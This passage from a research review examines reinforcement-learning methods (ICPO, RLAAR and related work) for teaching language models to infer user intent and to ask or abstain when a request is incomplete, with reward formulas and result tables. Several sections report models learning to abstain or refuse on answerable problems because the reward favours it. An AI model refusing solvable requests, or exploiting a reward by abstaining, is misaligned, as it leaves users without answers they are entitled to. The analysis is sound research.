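The overall averages combine very different results for the two kinds of advice. Compared with the literal reading, inferring the horizon and the rewards raised the average reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. The literal listener is a weak baseline for instructions because it picks at random whenever the named mushroom is unavailable, and any sensible inference about why the guide recommended that mushroom would do better. Descriptions already contain information that applies elsewhere, so there was less to gain from inference.

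The pragmatic listener probably did worse on descriptions because it allowed for exaggeration, while the participants had almost always told the truth. A guide who cares only about the forager's reward should sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1, so the listener treated the stated numbers as possibly exaggerated.

### When the model of the speaker is wrong

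Why should a more sophisticated reading do worse than a literal one? Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had analysed a closely related problem, in which a robot infers a person's goal from a demonstration. Let $D_0$ be a person who simply pursues the goal and $D_1$ one who acts so as to teach the robot. Robot $R_0$ assumes that it is watching the first kind of person, and $R_1$ assumes the second. If $U$ is the payoff that the person and the robot share, then

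$$U(D_1,R_1) \ge U(D_1,R_0) \ge U(D_0,R_0) \ge U(D_0,R_1).$$

Each inequality follows from a definition. $R_1$ is the best response to a teacher, so replacing it with $R_0$ can't help. A teacher adapts to $R_0$, and so does at least as well with it as someone who isn't teaching. $R_0$ is the best response to someone who isn't teaching, so replacing it with $R_1$ can't help either. So interpreting a teacher literally is never worse than interpreting someone who isn't teaching as if they were. Whether the literal reading is best for a mixed group of people depends on how many of them are teaching and how large the gaps are.

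The travel example shows the same problem in language. Suppose that customers don't think about their listener and pick any true phrase at random. Those who want a direct route now say "a cheap flight" a third of the time, so a customer who says this has a 60% chance of caring only about price. The direct flight is then slightly better, with an average score of 7.0 against 6.8. The literal listener books it, while the pragmatic listener treats the missing word as stronger evidence than it is and books the other flight.

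With real people, Milli and Dragan found a stronger result than their theorem predicted. They used data from 60 participants who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points, and the robot had to infer which colours were safe. Even when participants were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly. Its model of teaching was a leading one from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these demonstrations. It failed partly because it described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. Simulating that mixture of people lowered the robot's accuracy to 90%, which explains only part of the shortfall, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

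A model that predicts people's behaviour better doesn't necessarily solve this. Milli and Dragan give a small counterexample in which the better predictor is worse at inferring goals. The robot's prior treats two goals as equally common when one is in fact twice as common, and an inaccurate model of behaviour cancels out that error. Improving one part of the inference can therefore make the inferred reward less accurate.

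A wrong model of the speaker can be worse than taking the words literally, especially when the listener assumes that the speaker chooses words more carefully than they do. A policy trained on a reward inferred with such a model would learn to act on the designer's misreading in every similar conversation. Considering several models of the speaker, as Sumers and colleagues did with the horizon, limits the damage, but only for the kinds of error that the designer has thought of.

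### Inferred preferences and language models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to train a dialogue model by reinforcement learning on a reward inferred from users' words in this way. One reason may be that it is impossible to list everything a user might have said in open conversation, or all the preferences behind it. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, compared each message with a fixed list of short phrases from their training data, and participants in the mushroom experiment had only 25 possible utterances.

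Two recent studies come close. *Masked IRL* (2025) infers rewards from language and demonstrations, but for robots. *PragReST* (2026) uses GRPO to train language models on questions about implied meaning. Its reward comes from the model's own judgment of whether an answer is correct, not from an estimate of a user's preferences.

*CRAFT* (2026) reports a result by Nguyen that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learned from people's judgments scores the replies, is mathematically equivalent to approximating a pragmatic speaker in RSA. The reward model serves as the imagined listener. The speaker is the dialogue model, not the user, so the equivalence doesn't provide a way to infer what the user meant.

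The closest work on users' preferences is *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the flight task of Lin and colleagues. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one a simulated user preferred. The users don't describe what they want, so the model has to learn from these choices alone. Without special training, most of the models tested hardly improved after the first round. Van Steenkiste and Linzen explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that the models often relied on simple assumptions, such as everyone wanting the cheapest option.

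The researchers compared two sources of examples for training three models by imitation. One was an oracle that always recommended the flight the user would choose. The other was a Bayesian assistant, a program that updated its beliefs about the user by Bayes' rule and was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the fifth round.

| Model | No special training | Imitating the oracle | Imitating the Bayesian assistant |
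| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian assistant reached 81%. Training on its educated guesses worked better than training on the oracle's correct answers, probably because the guesses depended only on evidence also available to the language model. But in the first round, nothing in the conversation explains why the oracle's answer is right. The training also helped with hotel recommendations and online shopping.

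Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained models further in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The version of Gemma that had imitated the Bayesian assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version that had imitated the oracle. The first version's mistakes were also more reasonable, since it gave less probability to the option that the assistant ranked last.

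An outcome-only reward resembles the oracle because it favours any answer that turns out to be right, even a guess that the conversation gave no grounds for. These results are therefore some reason to reward a model for the inference that the evidence supports. However, they come from supervised imitation of a program that knew every possible preference in advance. Reinforcement learning averages over many attempts, so it might not show the same difference.

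## Rewarding questions when a request is incomplete (ICPO)

Designers who cannot infer what a speaker left unsaid can write the message themselves, so that they know what it lacks. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems in *ICPO*. They removed facts from some of the problems, and rewarded the model for holding back on those and for answering the rest correctly. The reward therefore depends on whether a fact is missing from the problem. The method's full name, Illocution-Calibrated Policy Optimization, suggests a broader reward that depends on what the user is doing with a message.

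### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Wang and colleagues argue that RLVR makes models overconfident because it rewards correct answers but not asking questions. They tested Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models in conversations that began with an incomplete problem. After RLVR, the models were more likely to answer without asking a question first.

An earlier paper by Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same tendency with different training data and a different algorithm. Song, Shi and Zhao trained four models on competition mathematics and then gave them problems that have no solution, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of unsolvable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or less.

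Training on preferences seems to push in the same direction. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that annotators usually judge one reply at a time, so they see that a clarifying question leaves the user without an answer but don't see the better answer it would have led to. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found a sign of this in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones.

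Laban and colleagues found that sharded conversations end better when the model makes its first attempt at an answer late, which is part of the case for holding back. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in every Qwen2.5 model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The test's design may explain some of this pattern. A conversation stops as soon as the model answers correctly. If the analysis measures progress against the number of turns that took place, a correct first attempt always counts as late, even if it came after only a few turns. The finding is consistent with the idea that early guesses do harm, but it is weak evidence for it.

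### How ICPO assigns rewards

Training starts with a complete problem $q$. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, removes one or two of its conditions at random to produce an incomplete version $q^*$. The model being trained then writes several replies to each problem. If the problem is complete, a program checks the answer, as in ordinary RLVR. If it is incomplete, DeepSeek-V3, as judge, sorts each reply into one of seven types. Wang and colleagues adapted these types from Herlihy and colleagues and the sharded test.

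The snowball problem from that test can illustrate the types. Jay wants 60 snowballs, and 2 melt every 15 minutes, but suppose the problem no longer gives how many he makes in an hour.

| Type of reply | Example | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer attempt | "It will take five hours." | 0 |
| Clarification (one question) | "How many snowballs does Jay make in an hour?" | 1 |
| Interrogation (several questions) | "How fast does Jay work? Are there any breaks? Are some already made?" | 1 |
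| Discussion | An explanation that the time depends on the rates of making and melting | 1 |
| Hedging | "Five hours at 20 an hour, or three hours at 28 an hour." | 1 |
| Refusal | "There isn't enough information to answer." | 1 |
| Missing | An empty reply | 0 |

Written out, the reward for a reply $o$ to a complete problem is

$$r(o \mid q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

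For an incomplete problem, let $\mathcal{M}_{\text{jud}}(o)$ be the type the judge assigns and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of five approved types: clarification, interrogation, discussion, hedging and refusal. The reward is then

$$r^*(o \mid q^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathcal{M}_{\text{jud}}(o) \in \mathcal{T}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training uses $r$ or $r^*$ according to which version of the problem the model received. Everything else is standard GRPO, which maximises

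$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\alpha, 1+\alpha)\,A_i\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of reply $i$ within its group of $G$ replies, and $\rho_i$ is the probability of that reply under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip removes any benefit from moving $\rho_i$ more than $\alpha$ away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. The last term penalises the policy for diverging from a reference model. Because ICPO changes only the problems and the rewards, a developer can add it to an existing RLVR system without altering the algorithm.

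Song and colleagues had used a very similar reward the year before. They gave 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem and 1 for "I don't know" on an unsolvable one. When one training problem in ten was unsolvable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unsolvable word problems instead of 8%, while its accuracy on ordinary school arithmetic fell from 90% to 85%. ICPO's main addition is the judge, which lets the model earn the reward with a question or a discussion in its own words.

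### When a deletion leaves the problem solvable

Both schemes assume that the altered problem has no answer, which can easily be false. If DeepSeek-V3 removes the melting from the snowball problem instead of the hourly rate, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so the answer is three hours. ICPO would give that correct answer a reward of 0 and reward a model for claiming that information is missing.

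Song and colleagues checked how often such alterations work. They asked language models to make competition problems unsolvable in one of five ways, and allowed them to skip unsuitable problems. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 samples by hand and found that OpenAI's o3-mini had succeeded in 87% of cases and GPT-4o in 67%. GPT-4o's failures were mostly problems that a reader could still solve or that were obviously broken. Wang and colleagues report no such check of DeepSeek-V3, so it is unknown what share of their supposedly incomplete problems were still solvable and trained the model to doubt a sound question.

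### One group of eight replies

Suppose the model writes eight replies to the snowball problem without the hourly rate. Two ask for the rate and six guess an answer. The rewards are 1, 1 and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The advantages are

$$A_{\text{ask}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{guess}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58.$$

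Training therefore reinforces the two questions. If two of the guesses happened to be five hours, a reward for matching the original answer would reinforce those guesses instead.

More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the group earns the reward, the advantages are

$$A_{1} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{0} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

The rarer a rewarded reply is, the more strongly the update reinforces it. Once six of the eight replies are questions, each question gets only +0.58 and each remaining guess gets −1.73. If no reply in a group earns the reward, the group provides no signal, so ICPO can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows occasionally.

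On the complete version of the problem, a question earns 0 and the correct answer earns 1, so the model cannot earn the full reward by asking every time and has to learn to tell the two versions apart.

### What the training changed

Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on a public collection of mathematics problems. They trained each model for 600 steps with ordinary RLVR and, separately, for 600 steps with ICPO, using eight replies per problem. They then tested the models on six sets of competition problems, all complete, and on sharded school arithmetic problems.

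| Model | Training | Complete problems, average accuracy | Sharded problems, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| | RLVR | 22.9 | 26.1 |
| | ICPO | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| | RLVR | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| | ICPO | 38.2 | 55.4 |

ICPO and RLVR were about equally accurate on complete problems. Each scored higher on some of the six sets, and the largest gap was 2.1 points. This is evidence that ICPO did not teach the model to ask for more information regardless of the problem, which would have lowered its accuracy on complete problems.

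The results on sharded problems fit the diagnosis less well. One of the paper's headings states that RLVR impairs multi-turn conversation, yet RLVR raised accuracy on these problems by 9.1 points for the smaller model and 11.8 for the larger. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' improved mathematical ability. RLVR may well have made the models more prone to guess, but in this test the gain in skill outweighed any harm from guessing.

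ICPO added another 6.7 and 8.2 points. The share of replies that did something other than answer rose by 93% after ICPO. That figure includes refusals, discussions and hedges as well as questions, so it does not show how much of the increase came from questions.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the set-up, so only comparisons within one paper are meaningful. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports a score of 58.9 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sharded school arithmetic, which is higher than ICPO's 55.4 after training.

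### The 75% improvement

The abstract of *ICPO* reports an average improvement of 75% in multi-turn conversation. The results section describes this as an improvement over RLVR, but the scores do not support this.

| Relative gain of ICPO on sharded problems | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over the untrained model | 93% | 56% | 75% |
| Over RLVR | 26% | 17% | 22% |

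The 75% is the gain over models with neither kind of training. For both models, ordinary RLVR accounts for nearly 60% of the points gained. ICPO improves on RLVR by about 22%, which is still considerable for such a small change to the reward.

### Is it only a matter of variety?

ICPO's improvement might come from keeping the model less rigid, so that it recovers more easily from a bad start, rather than from anything specific to incomplete requests. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few kinds of reply. Researchers track this with the policy's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same ones. Entropy fell to about 0.1 during RLVR but stayed near 0.3 under ICPO.

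Wang and colleagues answer this by comparing ICPO with methods designed to prevent the collapse. All of them started from the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Accuracy on sharded problems | Gain over GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO (ordinary RLVR) | 47.2 | – |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 47.7 | 0.5 |
| GRPO with Clip-higher | 48.9 | 1.7 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 50.2 | 3.0 |
| RL-PLUS | 51.6 | 4.4 |
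| ICPO | 55.4 | 8.2 |

Clip-higher, for example, relaxes the upper limit on $\rho_i$, so that an unlikely but successful reply can gain probability faster. None of the general methods matched ICPO, which suggests that variety alone does not explain the result. But RL-PLUS achieved more than half of ICPO's gain without any reward for asking, so variety may explain part of it. The sharded arithmetic test has only about 100 problems, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the exact gaps between methods are uncertain.

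The comparison also lacks the most informative baseline, a model trained on the same incomplete problems but rewarded for the fixed phrase "I don't know", as in the experiment of Song and colleagues. The other methods appear to have been trained only on complete problems, whereas ICPO was also trained on incomplete ones, so the improvement could come entirely from having seen problems that should not be answered. The baseline would show whether sorting replies into types adds anything.

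### Whose act the judge labels

The reward switches between $r$ and $r^*$ according to whether DeepSeek-V3 removed something from the problem, which the designers know because they set up the removal. Wang and colleagues describe the reward as conditioned on the user's illocutionary intent, but no part of the method identifies that intent.

Both versions of a problem have the same illocutionary force, because the user is requesting a solution whether or not the hourly rate is included. They differ in whether the content of the request is complete. ICPO's training data contain no messages in which the user performs a different act, such as reporting a fact, correcting the model or thinking aloud.

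The judge does label the model's illocutionary acts, recording whether the model asserted an answer, asked something or declined. The name makes better sense on this reading, because the reward teaches the model to assert an answer only when the problem supports one. DeVilling (2025) applies Austin's vocabulary to models in the same way in *The Polite Liar*. DeVilling argues that asserting that a meeting is at three means presenting oneself as being in a position to know, and that a model without access to the calendar is not in that position.

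DeVilling also separates two meanings of "calibrated", one about a model's probabilities and the other about its phrasing. A model is statistically calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are right. It can still phrase all of those answers as certainties, which would mislead users about the 30% that are wrong. ICPO works on the phrasing, since it rewards a kind of reply and doesn't use the model's probabilities. DeVilling's argument concerns training on human feedback, where raters tend to favour confident replies, but the distinction also applies to RLVR.

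### A refusal earns as much as a good question

All five approved types earn the same reward, although some help the user much more than others. A user who is asked "How many snowballs does Jay make in an hour?" knows exactly what to supply, while one who is told "There isn't enough information" has to work that out. The judge also doesn't check whether a question concerns the missing fact, so asking for Jay's age would earn 1. Scoring a question's content requires a different kind of reward.

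Herlihy and colleagues, who devised the original list of types, separated clarification (at most three questions) from interrogation (more than three) because every question takes effort from the user. An unlimited series of questions might reveal precisely what the user wants, but they call it "completely irrational for the user to engage with". They think a good reply balances the value of the eventual answer against the effort of getting there. ICPO drops the distinction between clarification and interrogation, and its reward has no term for effort.

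The sharded test is unlikely to expose this weakness, because its simulated user keeps supplying facts whether the model asks a precise question or just declines to answer. A model can therefore do very well by refusing until the user has supplied every fact. A real person who receives a bare refusal may rephrase the problem or give up. Wang and colleagues show one conversation in which the ICPO model names the missing quantity and asks for it, so the training did not reduce every reply to a refusal. However, the reward does not favour asking for missing information over simply refusing.

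### Asking more and asking at the right time

It is fairly easy to get a model to ask more questions but harder to get it to ask them when a person would, as Shaikh and colleagues found in 2023. They took conversations between people seeking emotional support and their helpers, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each helper's message from the conversation up to that point. They then compared where the helpers and the model asked follow-up questions, which seek more detail, and clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant.

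In a further experiment, the researchers added a prompt telling the model to ask both kinds of question where appropriate. They measured the model's agreement with the human helpers using Cohen's kappa, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| | Human helpers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages with a follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 42.3% |
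| Agreement on follow-up questions | 36.4 | 12.5 | 26.4 |
| Messages with a clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Agreement on clarifying questions | 48.5 | 0 | −1.7 |

The human figures for agreement come from a separate comparison between people. The prompt failed completely for clarifying questions. The model began to ask them, but its timing matched the humans' choices slightly less often than chance. Shaikh and colleagues also describe the improvement for follow-up questions as minimal. That seems too harsh because agreement roughly doubled, although the model asked 50% more questions than the human helpers.

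Newer models may behave differently, but a count of how often a model asks, like the 93% increase after ICPO, still cannot show whether it asks at the right time. ICPO has an advantage over a prompt here, because training on complete problems penalises needless questions. The steady scores on competition problems suggest that the models learned to distinguish complete problems from incomplete ones. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the models would recognise the right time to ask in conversations about subjects other than mathematics.

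### After the user replies

ICPO trains on single exchanges, as RLVR usually does, so the model learns to hold off on answering but gets no practice using what the user says next.

*Found in Conversation* indicates how much this second skill matters. Its first stage trained models by imitation to defer or ask while facts were missing and to answer once they had them all. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, from 44.7 to 55.6 on sharded arithmetic. The second stage trained the final answer. The model saw the same facts twice, once in a single message and once at the end of a conversation containing its own earlier replies, and training brought its word-by-word predictions in the second case closer to those in the first. Accuracy then reached 71.7, about the same as the 71.5 the model scored before either stage when it got all the facts at once.

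The first stage alone thus closed about 40% of the gap, and models with only that training tended to keep deferring when they should have answered. ICPO may not share this fault, since imitation and reinforcement learning can have different side effects. But teaching a model to wait is probably still only part of the solution, because the model must also combine the information it has gathered into a final answer.

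In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that asking or abstaining treats only a symptom. They had GPT-4o classify the causes of failed conversations about problems that the tested models could usually solve in one turn. It attributed between 70% and 90% of the failures to the model's own earlier replies, which the model carried forward even when they were wrong. Their remedy rewards a final reply that the model would also have been likely to give if it had received all the facts at once.

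The finding can also support ICPO, since a model that makes no early guess has no wrong guess to carry forward. This defence works only when the first message is visibly incomplete. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also study conversations in which the user first gives a full problem with a wrong number in it and later corrects the number. The model has no reason to delay its first answer, and ICPO would rightly reward it for answering. But the model then needs to abandon that answer after the correction, which ICPO never trains it to do.

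Corrections are also where the user's illocutionary act matters most. Suppose a model has told the user that Jay needs three hours, and the user adds "2 melt every 15 minutes". The user has only stated a fact, but it corrects the answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models often take such a fragment as a sign that the user accepts the answer so far, and build on it. A reward based on the user's intention would have to distinguish corrections from confirmations, but ICPO has no label for either.

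Liu, Zhu and colleagues also doubt that early answers are a mistake. They argue, without measuring it, that a provisional answer based on what a typical user would want is a sensible response to a vague message, and that users often prefer it to repeated requests for clarification. Mathematics does differ from most conversation in this respect, because a guess is usually worthless when a word problem lacks a number. Herlihy and colleagues distinguish critical gaps of this kind from minor ones, where a good reply is possible without the missing detail. In their sample of 600 messages to chatbots, just over 23% had a critical gap.

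ICPO treats every missing detail as critical. This will matter more in conversations outside mathematics, where Wang and colleagues plan to try the method. If a user asks for a soup recipe without saying how many people are coming, the most helpful reply is probably a recipe for four with a note on adjusting the quantities. ICPO would count that reply as an answer attempt and give it no reward.

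## Rewarding abstention until the request is complete (RLAAR)

ICPO rewards a model for holding back after an incomplete first message, but doesn't train it on later turns. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLAAR, which trains on whole conversations. RLAAR rewards a correct answer once the user has supplied every piece of the problem. If the conversation stops before that, it rewards abstention, which means saying that the question can't be answered yet.

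### Conversations that stop early

Each training conversation takes one of three forms. The user gives the whole problem in one message, reveals all of it one piece per turn, or stops before revealing every piece. In the first two cases, the model earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, which a program checks. In the third, it earns 1 if its final reply contains the word "Abstain". Anything else earns 0. The model writes its own reply at every turn, and that reply stays in the history it reads on later turns.

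RLAAR scores only the last reply, as an outcome-only reward does, but it stops some conversations early without signaling which turn will be the last. If a conversation stops after two of its four pieces, RLAAR scores the second reply, which would otherwise have gone unscored. This in effect gives turn-level rewards to a sample of early turns, without anyone having to judge what a good turn looks like.

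Long conversations seldom end in a correct answer at first, which would leave GRPO with little to learn from, so training follows a curriculum. It begins with complete problems, and the average reward over a few steps, $\bar r_0$, becomes the benchmark. The model then gets problems in two pieces, and moves on to one more piece whenever its recent average reward $\bar r$ satisfies

$$\bar r \ge \rho\,\bar r_0,$$

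where $\rho$ is normally 0.8. Once it has passed the stage with five pieces, the number varies at random for another 100 steps. The training data are 1,000 school arithmetic problems and 1,000 programming problems, with four conversations in each GRPO group. One conversation in ten stops early.

### What the training achieved

Li and colleagues used four of the sharded tasks from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Their main measure is the model's accuracy when it gets one piece of the request per turn, as a percentage of its accuracy when it gets all the pieces at once. They also cut conversations short and had GPT-4o judge whether the model said that it couldn't answer yet. The table gives Qwen3-8B's averages over the four tasks.

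| Training | All pieces at once | One piece per turn | Ratio | Correct abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.9 | 50.6 | 62.6 | 33.5 |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 47.9 | 62.7 | 49.0 |
| RLAAR | 81.4 | 60.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |

RLAAR improved accuracy in gradual conversations by ten points without lowering it on complete requests. The gain was largest on database queries, at 17 points, although the training data contained no database queries. The gain on software tool calls was less than four points.

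Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, left the ratio unchanged, but both accuracies fell. This result is little evidence about imitation in general, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was a poor teacher for this purpose. Its own ratio is only 56.6, and it abstained correctly 35.6% of the time. Imitation did help in *Found in Conversation*, where the examples showed a model deferring.

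The abstention score relies on GPT-4o's judgments, which agreed well with human ones on a sample of 100 arithmetic problems. But a model that abstained from everything would score 100%, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy.

Li and colleagues illustrate the change with a question about how many vines Steve needs to grow his cherry tomatoes. The original model assumes that he wants ten plants, answers at once, and is still wrong after the user gives the last fact. The RLAAR model abstains each turn until the end, when it correctly answers 21. Its first abstention lists missing information such as the number of plants and the number of vines per plant, which the user never supplies and the problem doesn't require. The missing facts were how many tomatoes people eat and how many a vine produces. A reward that checks only for the word "Abstain" doesn't penalize the model for listing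 the wrong facts.

It is less clear how much of the improvement depends on abstention. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen and colleagues compared RLAAR's published results for Qwen2.5-7B with their own method, which ties the final reply to the complete problem instead of rewarding abstention. RLAAR's average ratio was 76.4, while their method, trained without programming problems, reached 74.4. When they also told their model to abstain, it reached 77.3. The two approaches may therefore complement each other.

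The curriculum seems to matter, though its effect is erratic. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, training without it gave a ratio of 63.2, compared with 71.9 at $\rho = 0.8$. Raising $\rho$ to 0.9 gave about the same result as 0.8, but the model took 470 steps instead of 90 to reach the final stage. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.6 reduced the ratio to 40.9. Li and colleagues suggest that the model then moved on too fast to learn anything, but this doesn't explain why it did so much worse than a model that skipped the early stages. The paper gives one score per setting and no margins of error, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

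### How often to cut a conversation short

The most informative experiment varies $m$, the share of conversations that stop early. It also uses Qwen3-1.7B.

| Share cut short, $m$ | Ratio | Correct abstention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0 | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 0.1 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 0.2 | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 0.3 | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 0.4 | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 92.8 |

(The paper's text describes 64.3% as an abstention score, but in its table this is the ratio at $m = 0$.)

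With $m = 0$, the reward depends only on the final answer. The ratio still rose by 5.5 points, so practice with real follow-up turns helps even without a reward for waiting. But abstention fell. An early guess carries no direct penalty, and the simulated user supplies the next piece whatever the model writes. Cutting short one conversation in ten raised abstention by 51 points and the ratio by another 7.6.

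Larger shares did harm, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the model can't tell whether anything is missing, and that it answers a complete problem correctly with probability $a$. If it always abstains, it earns 1 whenever the conversation was cut short, which averages $m$. If it always answers, it averages $(1-m)a$. Abstaining pays more when

$$m > (1-m)\,a, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a < \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

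This threshold is 0.11 at $m = 0.1$, 0.25 at 0.2, 0.43 at 0.3, 0.67 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.5, where even a perfect solver gains nothing by answering.

The table roughly fits this calculation. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 44% of arithmetic problems and 15% of programming problems that arrived in pieces. At $m = 0.3$, the threshold almost reaches 44% and the ratio begins to fall sharply. At $m = 0.5$, the calculation predicts that the model never answers, but the model kept about a quarter of its accuracy, evidently because it could tell some complete problems from incomplete ones.

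To allow for this, $m$ can stand for the probability that something is missing given what the user has said so far. A model that is 90% sure the problem is complete should answer if $a$ is above 0.11, even if half of all training conversations stop early. Stopping a large share of training conversations early is therefore dangerous mainly for a model that is bad at recognising completeness.

An experiment by Tong, Zhang and colleagues (*Ask, Condition or Abstain*, 2026) supports this reading. They removed a premise from single-message problems and gave a reward of 1 for asking about it, 0.6 for a formula containing the unknown quantity and 0.3 for abstaining. They penalized an answer based on a stated assumption by 0.3 and one that silently invented the missing fact by 1. They too varied the share of incomplete problems.

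| Share incomplete | Score on incomplete problems | School arithmetic | Competition problems (AIME) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1 | 52.6 |

The trade-off is the same but much milder. These rewards favour abstaining more strongly than RLAAR's do, since a silent guess loses a point, and a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of problem apart could do no better than 50%, by never answering. The trained model still solved 82.1% of the arithmetic problems. Recognising a gap is probably easier when the whole problem is in one message, and the model had trained on supervised examples before reinforcement learning began.

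Tong and colleagues also found that abstention appeared early in training, while questions and formulas became common only gradually. Li and colleagues likewise say the collapse at high $m$ happens because abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems.

### When learning overshoots the threshold

The calculation treats each problem separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training that discourages guesses on hard problems can also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed this with trivia questions in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They gave the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for an error, and chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points on average.

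The researchers tracked 500 questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A larger model's probability of answering fell just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

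RLAAR doesn't penalize errors, so these results don't carry over directly, but its models can get stuck abstaining in a similar way. If all four conversations in a GRPO group end in "Abstain" on a complete problem, nothing pushes the model back towards answering. The curriculum may still advance, because its running average includes the rewards for abstaining. With a benchmark of 0.6, for example, the model needs an average of 0.48 to advance, and always abstaining earns 0.5 when $m = 0.5$.

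The threshold also doesn't distinguish incomplete problems from complete but hard ones. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem and can't tell whether it is complete, abstaining earns a higher average reward even at $m = 0.1$. The model may then tell a user who has supplied every fact that information is missing, and the user may look for something to add.

Caution on hard problems can be desirable in itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and scoring a correct answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and an error $-t/(1-t)$. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above $t$. With a target of 90%, an error scores −9. The designer chooses this threshold and states it to the model, whereas the threshold in RLAAR is a side effect of how many conversations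 stop early. In RLAAR, the model must also use the same word to mean "you haven't told me enough" and "I can't solve this".

### Deciding when a request is complete

All of this assumes the designer knows which requests are incomplete. RLAAR treats a request as incomplete whenever a piece is missing, and Li and colleagues don't report checking that every piece is necessary. Like ICPO, it may therefore penalise correct answers to problems that can be solved without the missing piece.

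Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) show in *Knowing When Not to Answer* how easily such errors arise. Their benchmark labels each conversation turn as incomplete or answerable. A language model generated 504 conversations about school arithmetic, small Python functions and sentences that describe a data record. Each conversation came with a list of the facts needed to answer, and a turn counts as answerable once the user has stated all of them.

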